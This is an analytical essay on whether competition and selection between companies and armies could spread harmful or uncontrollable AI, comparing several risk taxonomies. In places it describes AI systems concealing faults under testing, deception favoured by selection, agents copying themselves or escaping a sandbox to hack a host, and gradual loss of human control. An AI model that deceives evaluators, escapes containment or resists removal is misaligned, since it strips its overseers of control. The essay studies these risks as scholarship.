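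His narrower replies are better. One is that a company that breeds selfishness out of its systems may make them less fit, while other companies go on building fitter and more selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich can answer that those companies are breeders too, so the process is still domestication. That is true, but it concedes most of what matters, because domesticated systems can still harm people. A trading agent that breaks the law exactly as its owner hoped is perfectly domesticated, and it still harms the people it cheats. The reply therefore supports the claim that competition can spread harmful AI wherever no authority can reach every developer, but not the claim that AI systems will escape their owners' control.

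To explain how AIs could come to have selfish aims, Hendrycks appeals to concealment, the fear that an AI will behave well only under inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Boudry and Friederich call this close to circular, because an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them. They add that a truly Darwinian account would need deception to increase slightly in each of many generations, without developers ever noticing it and selecting against it effectively.

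The charge of circularity holds against the argument about an AI with a secret plan, but not against the argument about a fault that tests fail to detect. In the worked example, the concealed agents came to outnumber the detectable ones without needing to want anything. Nobody in this dispute estimates how often such faults arise or how reliably one model passes them to the next, so the size of the effect is unknown.

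Hendrycks's remaining reply is that selection may come too late. Nobody could shut down the internet today to design a more secure one, because everyone would have to give it up at once. An AI that a power grid could not run without would still count as domesticated under the reproduction test, which suggests that the test leaves out whether people are still able to remove the system.

People who switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome depended on having a browser, but not on Internet Explorer in particular. The reply that people depend on AI systems is therefore persuasive where a system has no ready substitute, or where replacing it would interrupt something people cannot go without, even briefly.

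### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Ecosystem scenarios are roughly what Boudry and Friederich call going feral. A press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, suggests that AI agents may soon meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution.

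One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared, and so did parasites of the parasites, though all of them were kept confined. They believe some current methods are gradually moving towards such an ecosystem. Their leading case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests whether the new version is worth keeping.

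In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a May 2026 response, Boudry points out that the machine's designers chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right about this example, which counts as breeding by either side's definitions. In the version Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

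Müller and colleagues have a more serious objection to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders choose cows for the taste of their milk and maize for the size of its stalks, and neither trait affects how easily people can control a cow or a field. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and humans control other species largely because humans are cleverer. Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger without making them harder to control, so ability does not bring a wish to dominate. This reply addresses the systems' motives but not the difficulty of supervising them. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a general agent that understands its task better than its supervisor does can make mistakes the supervisor won't recognise, whatever its motives.

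Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls which AI systems spread. Many developers publish open-weight models, which users, hobbyists and competitors can download and alter. A company may select for docility, and then a platform may select for addictive conversation and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry compares this with medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops according to their own preferences, without a central plan. He argues that such varied preferences should make it less likely that all AIs develop the same bad trait, and that any harm that follows comes from human intentions, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. He is probably right that varied preferences produce variety, but they stop doing so once most selectors want the same thing, and nearly all of them want results at low cost.

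Two months later, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even controlled breeding can fail. Evaluators of complex AI can test only how a system behaves, and a rare catastrophic failure may never occur during testing. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that breeders always worked this way until modern genetics. The comparison is incomplete because every copy of an AI model has the same fault, whereas a dog with a rare and dangerous temperament may maul one person and have harmless siblings.

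They also disagree about deception. Boudry holds that a language model only appears to deceive, because once it is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is doubtful even on his own terms. Companies decide which models to keep and build on partly by how well they seem to perform, so a model that makes its errors look like successes is more likely to be chosen. He objects that laboratories retrain models that deceive, but they can correct only the deception they find.

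To assess how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They grant that this is not yet evolution. A reader's comment on Boudry's July essay added a newer case, in which agents built on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape is bad in itself, but it becomes evolution only if the escaped systems leave varied descendants that compete over many generations.

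Both sides want to keep self-replicating AI agents from getting loose. Boudry supports a ban on releasing them, though he expects that some will eventually escape by accident or malice. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has not produced a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues fear something more like antibiotic resistance, where every imperfect attempt at control favours the strains that evade it. Neither comparison is conclusive, because computer viruses rarely evolve by themselves and bacteria, unlike AI agents, can't write code.

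Regulators would need to recognise when AI evolution changes from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find this distinction useful but hard to govern with until it can be measured. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to existing AI risk management, because the usual checks for capability or bias would not detect evolvability.

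### Incentives not to destroy humanity

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne considered the hope that powerful AI might be indifferent to people and leave them alone. They replied that there would be strong selection pressure to design AI systems that are not indifferent, since people want AI workers that pursue goals on their behalf. Svarc accepts this in *Defending Alignment* but denies that it is a reason for alarm unless AIs that care about human affairs tend to destroy humanity. If incentives favour AIs that are engaged with people, he argues, they should favour even more strongly AIs with no desire to destroy humanity.

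That seems right about desires, and it fits with what Boudry and Friederich say about dogs. It is less useful against Hendrycks, whose selfish AIs need no desires. Svarc also compares AIs that promote some people's welfare over others' with nation-states, which do the same without anyone concluding that they will destroy humanity. To make that conclusion plausible, he says, a critic would have to describe a mechanism, perhaps including weapons that could do it and the psychology of the people in charge of them. Such a mechanism would be hard to describe for an advertising agent. But an AI that a government has connected to its nuclear forces already has the weapons, and it could contribute to a disaster without wanting one.

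### Customers and commanders as breeders

Boudry and Friederich use the example of armed forces to show that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army that keeps only the systems best at finding and destroying targets has complete control over their reproduction and ends up with lethal ones. They also quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which a military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, and the winners program its printers to make more of their kind. People chose to hold the contest, but the fighting determines which robots survive, so the scenario is closer to blind selection than to breeding.

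Most armies would select AI systems carefully, but the traits they want are harder to select for than those a company's customers want. Customers want an AI that obeys them, while commanders want one that is both obedient and aggressive towards an enemy. Dog breeding shows that this combination is possible, since breeders have produced dogs that attack strangers or other dogs but tolerate their owners. However, some of these dogs attack their owners too.

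Aggression and obedience conflict when a commander orders an AI weapon to break off an attack. Suppose an army tests two designs, and one hits slightly more targets because it sometimes ignores that order. If the testers count only hits, they will choose the disobedient design without wanting disobedience, much as the simulated market that charged for length ended up with wrong answers. They can in principle select for both traits by failing any design that ignores an order to stop, but only if they measure obedience as carefully as lethality.

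Obedience is the harder trait to measure. If the faulty design ignores 1% of orders to stop, an exercise with five such orders has about a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and the army would need 299 orders to have a 95% chance. A company whose customer-service agent ignored 1% of requests to stop would see about 100 failures in the first 10,000 requests. Armies can simulate as many attacks as they like, but a simulation helps only if the weapon behaves in it as it would in battle, and real battles are too rare to check this often.

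Commanders have a stronger motive than companies to choose AI systems carefully. A weapon that disobeys may kill their own soldiers, whereas a company can profit from an AI that obeys its customers and harms everyone else. But the enemy also affects which systems are selected, because it destroys those it can find or jam, and the army copies the survivors. A weapon that needs no radio link survives jamming better, but nobody can call it back once it has left. Commanders may choose that trait knowingly, but the enemy's actions make it valuable. Companies face a milder form of this selection when spam filters block clumsy messages and the better-disguised ones spread.

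Secrecy makes it harder for commanders to judge the AI systems they have selected. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and advertise their safety, but an army that published its weapons' failures would help its enemies. Outside researchers cannot examine a secret system, and other armies may repeat its mistakes. Companies also keep secrets, but customers use their products and complain about them, and journalists and courts sometimes examine them too. However, secrecy also helps an army control copying, because it can know how many copies of a secret weapon exist and who has them. A company gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model. The feral AIs that worry both Boudry and Müller therefore seem more likely to descend from commercial models than from secret military ones, unless somebody steals a military model.

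Companies are always in a hurry, since each wants to sell before its rivals do. An army can usually test for longer in peacetime, but in war it is under more pressure than a company. A company that discovers a dangerous fault can withdraw its product and lose money, and a government can order competitors to withdraw theirs. An army that discovers the same fault in the middle of a campaign may have to choose between using the weapon and losing, and nobody has the authority to make the other side stop as well. Its commanders would still decide which systems to copy, but while the fighting lasted they could hardly reject one that was winning.

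## How risk taxonomies place corporate and military racing

Writers who classify AI risks must decide whether to treat corporate and military racing as one danger, since an army afraid to give up a winning weapon looks much like a company afraid to give up a profitable product. This matters because readers will look for the same causes and remedies in risks that share a heading. Hendrycks and colleagues, who sort catastrophic risks by cause, put the two together under the AI race. They describe the race as an environmental or structural cause, meaning that the danger comes from the situation competitors are in. In their scheme, malicious use is intentional, failures inside organisations are accidental, and the danger from "rogue AIs" that escape control is internal to the technology.

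The paper's chapter on the race covers armed forces first, then companies, and then describes both as one evolutionary process. The paper had 225 citations by November 2025, which means many later writers have seen the two races presented this way.

### Armed forces first

The military half begins with autonomous weapons, which find, select and kill targets without human intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these weapons to fight far better than people, and they mention an AI agent that beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020. They also report that a drone working without human oversight hunted down retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, probably the first such use on a battlefield, and that Israel used a swarm of AI-guided drones in combat in May 2021. Their main worry is that wars will become more common, because leaders who can attack without losing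 soldiers face less opposition at home.

In 2015, a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. AI could make such cyberattacks more frequent and harder to trace. A government that cannot tell who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation.

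Most of this would be dangerous even without a race. A state that had autonomous weapons when nobody else did would have even less to lose by going to war, and an untraceable cyberattack needs only one attacker. Competition matters most in the account of automated warfare. In that account, AI systems speed up the fighting until people cannot follow it, so armies hand more decisions to AI systems, which speeds up the fighting again. Neither army can safely return those decisions to people unless the other does too, because its officers would respond too late.

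Hendrycks and colleagues have less evidence that governments would automate retaliation. They cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Some people suggested that it might one day launch counterattacks without human involvement. But mistakenly blocking a harmless message does little damage, so a government might automate blocking without being willing to automate retaliation. The suggestion about counterattacks also doesn't show that the agency had decided to build that capability.

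### Flash war

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the military race with a story that ends in what they call a flash war. Officials begin by asking AI systems for strategic advice, and they follow it more and more because it is so good. Then a new weapon leaves its targets less time to respond, and the officials hand over retaliation to AI as well. One day a single system detects an attack that is not happening and strikes back at once. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war devastates both sides and ends before anybody understands how it began.

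The term "flash war" comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and turned an ordinary fluctuation into a collapse that wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the market quickly recovered, whereas a flash war could be catastrophic. Critch and Russell (2023) use the same crash as an example in *TASRA*, a classification of AI risks to whole societies, and point out that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

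The crash shows that programs with many owners can together produce a result that none of them chose. It is weaker evidence about how a war might start. Trading programs respond to every price change, so disturbances reach them constantly, whereas a retaliation system would respond only to signs of an attack, from either a false alarm or a real incident.

The danger therefore depends on how often false alarms occur and how many of them people catch. Suppose that each of two armies receives one convincing false alarm every ten years, and that an officer on duty recognises 99 out of 100 of them. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk grows:

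| Who decides on retaliation | Average time between accidental wars |
|---|---|
| Officers on both sides | 500 years |
| Officers on one side, AI on the other | About 10 years |
| AI on both sides | 5 years |

If one army keeps its officers while its enemy automates, the risk is only half what it would be if both automated, because the officers cannot catch the enemy's false alarms. An automated system could match the officers if it raised a hundredth as many convincing false alarms as they receive, and better sensors might achieve some of that reduction. Military strength doesn't reduce the risk of such accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who observed that deterrence is a way to reduce attacks, not accidents.

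Hendrycks and colleagues use the historical example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. His instructions were to treat such a report as a real attack, but he judged it to be a false alarm, which turned out to have been caused by a rare technical fault. They argue that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. The example illustrates the danger of automation well, but it partly counts against their prediction that rivalry removes human checks, because the Soviet Union still had a person between its sensors and its missiles after more than three decades of nuclear competition. That protection was fragile, though, because it depended on Petrov ignoring his instructions.

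### Companies and their disasters

The corporate half starts with the technology industry. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day. Within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying then about things the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". The email is the most direct evidence in the chapter that a sense of urgency affects decisions about safety. But Schillace was writing about faults that can be fixed later, which include most faults in a search engine but may not include those in a retaliation system.

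Hendrycks and colleagues then describe three older disasters:

- **Ford Pinto.** To compete with imported cars, Ford planned to design and manufacture a new model in only 25 months. The Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision.
- **Boeing 737 MAX.** Boeing hurried to match a rival aircraft from Airbus and added an automatic system meant to keep the plane stable. After inadequate testing and pilot training, two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people.
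- **Bhopal.** In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in India that belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide. It killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The company had cut spending on maintenance and staff training as its profits fell.

Ford and Boeing were hurrying because of particular rivals, so their cases fit the argument well. Bhopal fits less well, because a company without competitors may also cut maintenance when its profits fall. All three cases support the claim that commercial pressure can weaken safety, but only Boeing's also involved giving control to a machine that its human supervisors were not prepared to oversee.

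Hendrycks's 2023 paper uses aviation as an example of a competitive industry that a regulator keeps safe. Boeing's case also complicates that example, because the regulator had approved the 737 MAX. Strict approval of new designs evidently makes competition much safer, but it does not make every design safe.

The corporate disasters killed many people without threatening humanity, while the most frightening military examples were near misses that could have killed millions. Besides Petrov, Hendrycks and colleagues describe Vasili Arkhipov, who persuaded the captain of a Soviet submarine not to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, after the captain and the political officer had both agreed to launch it. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. These examples suggest that military failures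 could do far more damage, but they don't show that armed forces are under more pressure than companies to cut safety.

In their next chapter, on organisational risks, Hendrycks and colleagues stress that disasters can also happen without competition. Their examples include the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and the Chernobyl accident in the same year. They also cite the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk, which caused at least 66 confirmed deaths. They say that the facility, as a state operation, was not under significant competitive pressure.

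It is odd to rule out competition as a cause of failures at a military laboratory that worked with anthrax during the Cold War. The laboratory had no customers to lose, but it belonged to armed forces that were competing with those of the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues may mean only that nobody was hurrying the staff, since they blame a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Yet they blame competition for a pesticide company's poor maintenance while ruling it out for the laboratory's. If corporate and military races are instances of one process, the laboratory needed the same scrutiny as the company.

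### Two stories and one winner

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect competition to change the whole economy. Companies that replace workers with cheaper and faster AI systems will beat those that don't, much as mechanical looms beat manual ones. AI systems could then take over AI research. In their example, 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, may make decades of progress in a few months. The copies would do a million researcher-years of work each year, but experiments also need computers and time, so progress would probably speed up by less than the labor increases. This passage is in the corporate half, but a government laboratory with the same system would have the same advantage.

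The chapter's other story is about an automated economy. It ends the part on evolution, which follows the sections on the two races, but its competitors are companies. People delegate simple tasks, such as drafting emails, to AI systems. Companies then automate whole departments, and their rivals feel compelled to follow. The AI systems deal mostly with one another, and business moves too fast for people to keep up, so they hand over still more. They stop learning skills they no longer need, and some come to believe that AI systems deserve rights. Meanwhile, companies keep copying the best-performing AI systems, including some that are deceptive or good at protecting themselves. When these systems begin to do harm, nobody can switch them off.

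The military story ends in sudden war and the corporate story in slow dependence, but in both, people give up control in small steps. They do so for much the same reason, because officers cannot keep up with automated attacks and managers cannot keep up with automated business. The officials in the military story also have years to change course, and they waste them. They discover their mistake in a single moment, whereas people in the corporate story may never notice a point at which they lost control.

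The immediate cause of the harm also differs. In the military story, one system makes a mistake about an attack, and the others do what their owners set them up to do. None of them has to be selfish, even in Hendrycks's broad sense. In the corporate story, selection has spread traits that make AI systems harmful and hard to remove.

In the part on evolution, Hendrycks and colleagues move "beyond these specific races" to describe the loss of control as a general evolutionary trend. Their main new example of selection is the software that recommends posts and videos. Platforms keep and refine the versions that hold users' attention and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. This example easily satisfies Lewontin's conditions, since platforms can compare many versions and copy the most successful ones.

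Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition has overcome the good intentions of AI developers. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but it adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-focused employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it too needed to sell products. These histories show that competition for money can change what an organisation does. They are weaker evidence for the claim that people have "only nominal influence" over which AI systems spread, because a company that sells products can still refuse to sell some of them.

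The evolutionary part of the chapter contains no example from armed forces. This is a gap because the conditions for selection are harder to meet in some military settings. A country might have a single system for nuclear retaliation and replace it once in 20 years, which leaves very little variation or turnover for selection to act on. Small drones would be a better case, since armies build them in large numbers and copy the designs that survive. Hendrycks and colleagues could have used drones to connect the evolutionary account to the military race, but they extend the account without such an example.

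They conclude that the winner of the race would be neither a state nor a company but "AIs themselves". This describes the end of the corporate story but not the flash war, which nobody wins and in which the AI systems gain nothing from the destruction they cause. The evolutionary account therefore explains the corporate catastrophe much better than the military one.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless use each half of the race to explain the other. They draw the idea of a flash war from the stock market, and they explain why leaders gamble with extinction partly by comparing them with companies whose emissions add up to climate change. They also introduce the whole AI race, including its corporate half, by comparing it to the nuclear arms race. These comparisons show that companies and states can face the same kind of collective-action problem, but not that it is equally severe or equally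 hard to escape for both.

### How other classifications divide the subject

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) aims to reconcile competing lists of AI risks, and by March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One of its 24 subdomains, which are grouped into seven domains, is "Competitive dynamics". It covers both corporate and military races, since it concerns competition by "AI developers or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage. Most of the longer description is about companies that neglect safety to stay ahead, but it also mentions a military arms race in which countries might make "bad bets" such as letting AI carry out cyberattacks on its own. The entry cites Hendrycks and colleagues four times, so it is not independent support for grouping the two races together.

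The repository divides the rest of the selection argument among several categories. It places autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear arsenals under malicious actors and misuse, and organisations that hand control to AI to stay competitive under loss of human agency. Selection pressures and escalating military tensions both fall under multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. A flash war would involve all of these subdomains as well as competitive dynamics.

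Slattery and colleagues usually link autonomous weapons to deliberate decisions by the people who control them, though they accept that weapons can also fail in ways nobody intended. The link fits a drone sent to kill, but not a system that retaliates by mistake. A reader who looked for military dangers only under misuse would miss the possibility that two governments could start a war that neither wanted.

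The subdomain that includes weapons appears in 60% of the documents, and competitive dynamics in 21%. Slattery and colleagues did not estimate how likely or severe any risk is, so these figures measure only how often documents list each subdomain. They may undercount racing, because an author can treat competition as a cause of many risks without listing it as a risk. The coding is also rough. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues has a passage on human "enfeeblement", but loss of human agency is not among the six subdomains that Slattery and colleagues assigned to it.

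They found 11 of their subdomains in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These included weapons and mass harm but not competitive dynamics. They had stopped adding documents by the end of 2025, before Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Critch and Russell instead sort harms by accountability, asking who created the harmful AI technology and what those creators intended. If no unified group is mainly responsible, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". If one is, they distinguish accidents, indifference and deliberate harm. Deliberate harm by a government falls under "state weaponization".

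Critch and Russell treat competition mainly under diffusion of responsibility, where they tell a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because automated companies work faster and more cheaply, and those that insist on human workers fall behind. Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another because this speeds up trades. In time, a group of them can mine, build, transport and manufacture everything it needs without human help. The group then has no economic reason to protect people, and it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until human survival is in doubt.

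In their section on state weaponization, they consider the hope that countries might settle disputes through drone battles in which nobody dies, and warn that the same technology could soon allow mass killing. They then discuss how AI might help negotiators prevent wars. They explain why states might use AI to kill, but they do not describe a race or explain why a state that wanted to keep a human check would give up that check.

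Critch and Russell's own questions would instead classify an accidental war as diffusion of responsibility, alongside the stock market crash and the production web. If two armies' systems escalated a false alarm into war, no unified group would be mainly responsible. Sorting by accountability therefore separates deliberate military harm from corporate harm but groups accidental war with corporate racing. This seems right, because an agreement that binds all the competitors would address both accidental war and the production web, whereas a government that wants to kill people calls for a different response.

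Other writers concentrate on slow change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over society through ordinary trends and incentives, without any hostile AI or sudden technical advance. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises this as a slow loss of control over systems such as politics, the economy and culture, but does not list armed forces among them. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a diagram based on such a scenario shows AI displacing people from work until they cannot afford basic necessities. The same paper describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, which fits both stories by Hendrycks and colleagues until the false alarm sounds.

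*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A large war could interrupt that progress by destroying the factories and networks that AI depends on. The risk of a flash war is therefore partly a reason, though not a reassuring one, to doubt that gradual scenarios will run their full course.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, classify political scenarios instead of kinds of harm. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. In one of their scenarios, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. In another, called "Light-Touch", private companies continue to lead with little regulation. They list "arms race" as a drawback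 of the first and "corporate racing" as a drawback of the second, and rate the risks of each:

| Risk | Government race | Corporate race |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| War between great powers | High | Mid |
| Misuse by malicious or careless people | Low | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar "lock-in" | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher think that the corporate race is as likely as the government race to end in loss of control, and that the government race brings a greater danger of war. These ratings are their own judgements, but they are useful because they separate the two risks. However, a government race to build powerful AI is not quite the same as a race to automate weapons, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether officers or managers will give up their checks sooner.

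### Do these writers merge the pressure and separate the stakes?

The table below compares these writers' views on whether one kind of pressure drives both the corporate and military races, and whether war makes the outcome worse.

| Source | Place of military racing | Mechanism | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Its own half of the chapter on the AI race | Competitive pressure, later described as natural selection | Extinction, or displacement by AI |
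| Slattery and colleagues | Shares an entry with corporate racing; weapons are elsewhere | Haste to gain strategic or economic advantage | Unsafe systems and harmful "bad bets" |
| Critch and Russell | No racing category; deliberate state violence is separate | Competition among companies; deliberate use by states | Extinction through companies; mass killing by states |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Not among the systems in the summary above | Ordinary trends and incentives | Existential catastrophe |
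| Barnett and Scher | A drawback of a government-led project | A race to build advanced AI | Extinction through loss of control |

Barnett and Scher come closest to this expectation, since they rate the two races the same for loss of control but differently for war. Slattery and colleagues also combine the two pressures in one entry. They classify weapons separately because weapons involve deliberate harm, and they do not claim that military racing is worse.

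Hendrycks and colleagues clearly treat the pressure in both races as the same. They describe "strong pressures" to reduce human oversight "in various settings" and then explain all of them as evolution. They separate the stakes less clearly. Their only direct comparison is that markets recovered from the Flash Crash, while the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. This compares a war with a brief market collapse rather than with the takeover of the economy that they fear from corporate racing. They see a threat to human survival in both races, and they call a failure to stop "AI races", in the plural, the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their wording therefore supports the same-pressure reading. Mainly their choice of examples supports the sharpest-case reading, since a nuclear exchange leaves less room for recovery than a defective car.

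Critch and Russell contradict the expectation. They give companies and states different mechanisms, and their worst outcome comes from companies, whose production web may end humanity. Their section on state weaponization warns of "unprecedented violence and death" but doesn't mention extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* notes that they did not explicitly consider the killing of all humans as a category, so this difference may not be a deliberate ranking. Still, a writer can take military AI very seriously and see ordinary business as the gravest danger of competition.

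Corporate and military racing may also stop being separate categories. Barnett and Scher doubt that the Light-Touch scenario can last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI grows more important to armies and economies. The same laboratories could then move from a corporate race into a race between states. Their managers would still have commercial reasons to hurry, and officials who might have slowed them down would have their own reasons not to.

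## How competition acts on companies and on states

When a laboratory moves from a race between companies into a race between states, its new rivals face different consequences for losing. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt within months, whereas a state that loses a war usually survives. Selection arguments depend on what happens to those that fall behind, and on whether selection acts on AI systems, ways of supervising them, companies or states.

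### What competition selects

Each of these four things can become more common or disappear, but not by the same route:

| What spreads | How it becomes more common | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Developers and customers run more copies | They withdraw it |
| A way of supervising AI | More organisations adopt it | Organisations drop it |
| A company | It grows | It closes, or another company buys it |
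| A state | It gains people or territory | Another state conquers it, or it merges or breaks up |

The use of an AI practice can spread or decline independently of whether the organisations using it survive. Every army could drop its human checks without a single state disappearing, and an advertising company could go bankrupt while dozens of its rivals kept using the same AI system. Anyone who claims that selection favours unsupervised AI therefore has to specify whether the practice or the organisations using it are becoming more common.

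The choice of what to count also affects whether an event appears in the Price equation as selection or as change in transmission. If an army drops its human check, that is a change in transmission when we count armies, because the same army continues with a different trait. When we count ways of supervising AI, it is selection, because one way has lost a user and another has gained one. Either count is legitimate, but Hendrycks's animal examples fit only selection in which bearers of a trait survive or die. A lion cannot respond to a gentler rival's success by giving up killing cubs, whereas an army can change its practice after watching another army and can later change back.

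### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Competition can spread a practice in three ways. Organisations without the practice can disappear (elimination), copy organisations that have it (imitation), or adopt it early because they fear losing (anticipation). For example, an advertising company that reads everything its AI writes might lose its clients and close, stop reading after seeing a rival prosper without doing so, or stop before any rival has.

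Writers on AI races often warn that careful organisations will be "outcompeted", which can mean three things. The scenarios of Hendrycks and colleagues include all of them. Companies that replace workers with AI beat those that don't, managers feel compelled to follow their rivals, and officials let AI control retaliation because they fear an attack that has never happened. Mechanical looms ruined the owners of manual ones, but the military scenario doesn't show that careful armies would meet a similar end, because its officials automate to prevent the attack that would test this.

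Elimination spreads only practices that help their users survive, whether or not anyone understands why. A practice can spread by imitation if it merely looks successful, and by anticipation if people merely believe it will succeed. Two armies could therefore automate retaliation because each believed that machines were better at it, even if officers were better in every respect, and neither would find out as long as no war came.

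These mechanisms also call for different remedies. Inspectors who could confirm that the enemy still had officers in charge would remove much of the reason to act in anticipation. A company losing money because its rival has fewer staff instead needs a rule that binds the rival too. Publishing the failures of unsupervised systems would do most to reduce imitation, since organisations copy what they think has worked.

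### How a market selects companies

Economists usually assumed that companies maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian objected that this assumption is no guide to action when the results of each decision are uncertain. He argued that economists could do without it, because companies that make some profit survive and those that make losses disappear, even if their managers have no idea what they are doing.

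The economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned anything or changed direction.

His more practical example is about wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he does not adjust his workforce. The average company will still end up with fewer workers relative to its machinery, because companies that already relied more on machines have lower costs and survive more often. Similarly, every manager could sincerely promise to keep the company's human checks, and do so, yet a few years of bankruptcies could still leave the economy with far fewer checks. Surveys of managers' intentions would not detect this change, because it comes entirely from the elimination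 of companies.

Alchian also stressed that survival depends on doing better than actual rivals, not on reaching some ideal. The fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. If every advertising company has to read its advertisements, none will be driven out of business by a rival that skips the reading. A competitive market is therefore compatible with strict supervision, as long as the same rules apply to every company.

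Luck also affects which companies survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and a dozen or so would last a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. These pairs lasted by luck alone, so a company's long life is weak evidence that its methods are good.

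Luck is a particular problem when the danger is rare. If companies save money by dropping their human checks but take on a 1% chance each year of a ruinous accident, about 90% of them will have had no accident after ten years. All of those would pass Alchian's test of realised profit, and other companies would copy them.

Alchian expected a great deal of copying, because managers who cannot tell which decision is best can follow the usual practice and avoid choices that would look "inexcusable" if they went wrong. Some of the mistakes imitators make also turn out to be improvements. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

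The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how companies preserve and pass on a successful practice. If a company succeeds without knowing why, others cannot tell what to copy. Selection is also weak where competition is weak. The copying problem is serious for complicated practices, such as a good way of running a factory. It matters less for the loss of oversight, because ceasing to check something is about the easiest practice to copy.

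### From markets to states

Kenneth Waltz applied a similar idea to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of structural realism. Structural realists explain what states do mainly by their position in a system that has no government above it. Waltz compared this system to a market, because both arise without design from firms or states that look after themselves. States that neglect their defence come to harm, and rivals copy the armies that win.

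Realists had more often compared states to people in a state of nature, with no ruler over them. *State of nature versus states as firms* (Tong, 2024) contrasts this analogy with the comparison of states to firms. The firm analogy suits an argument about selection better, since Waltz needs to assume only that states want to survive and that careless ones suffer for it.

Waltz himself noted that firms die much more often than states. He bet that the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda were more likely to exist in a hundred years than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, though nobody conquered it. Waltz later explained that he had in mind markets with a few large firms, where competition limits what each firm can do but doesn't determine what it will do. Selection arguments about AI often need competition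 to have a stronger effect, because they predict that it will determine what companies and states do.

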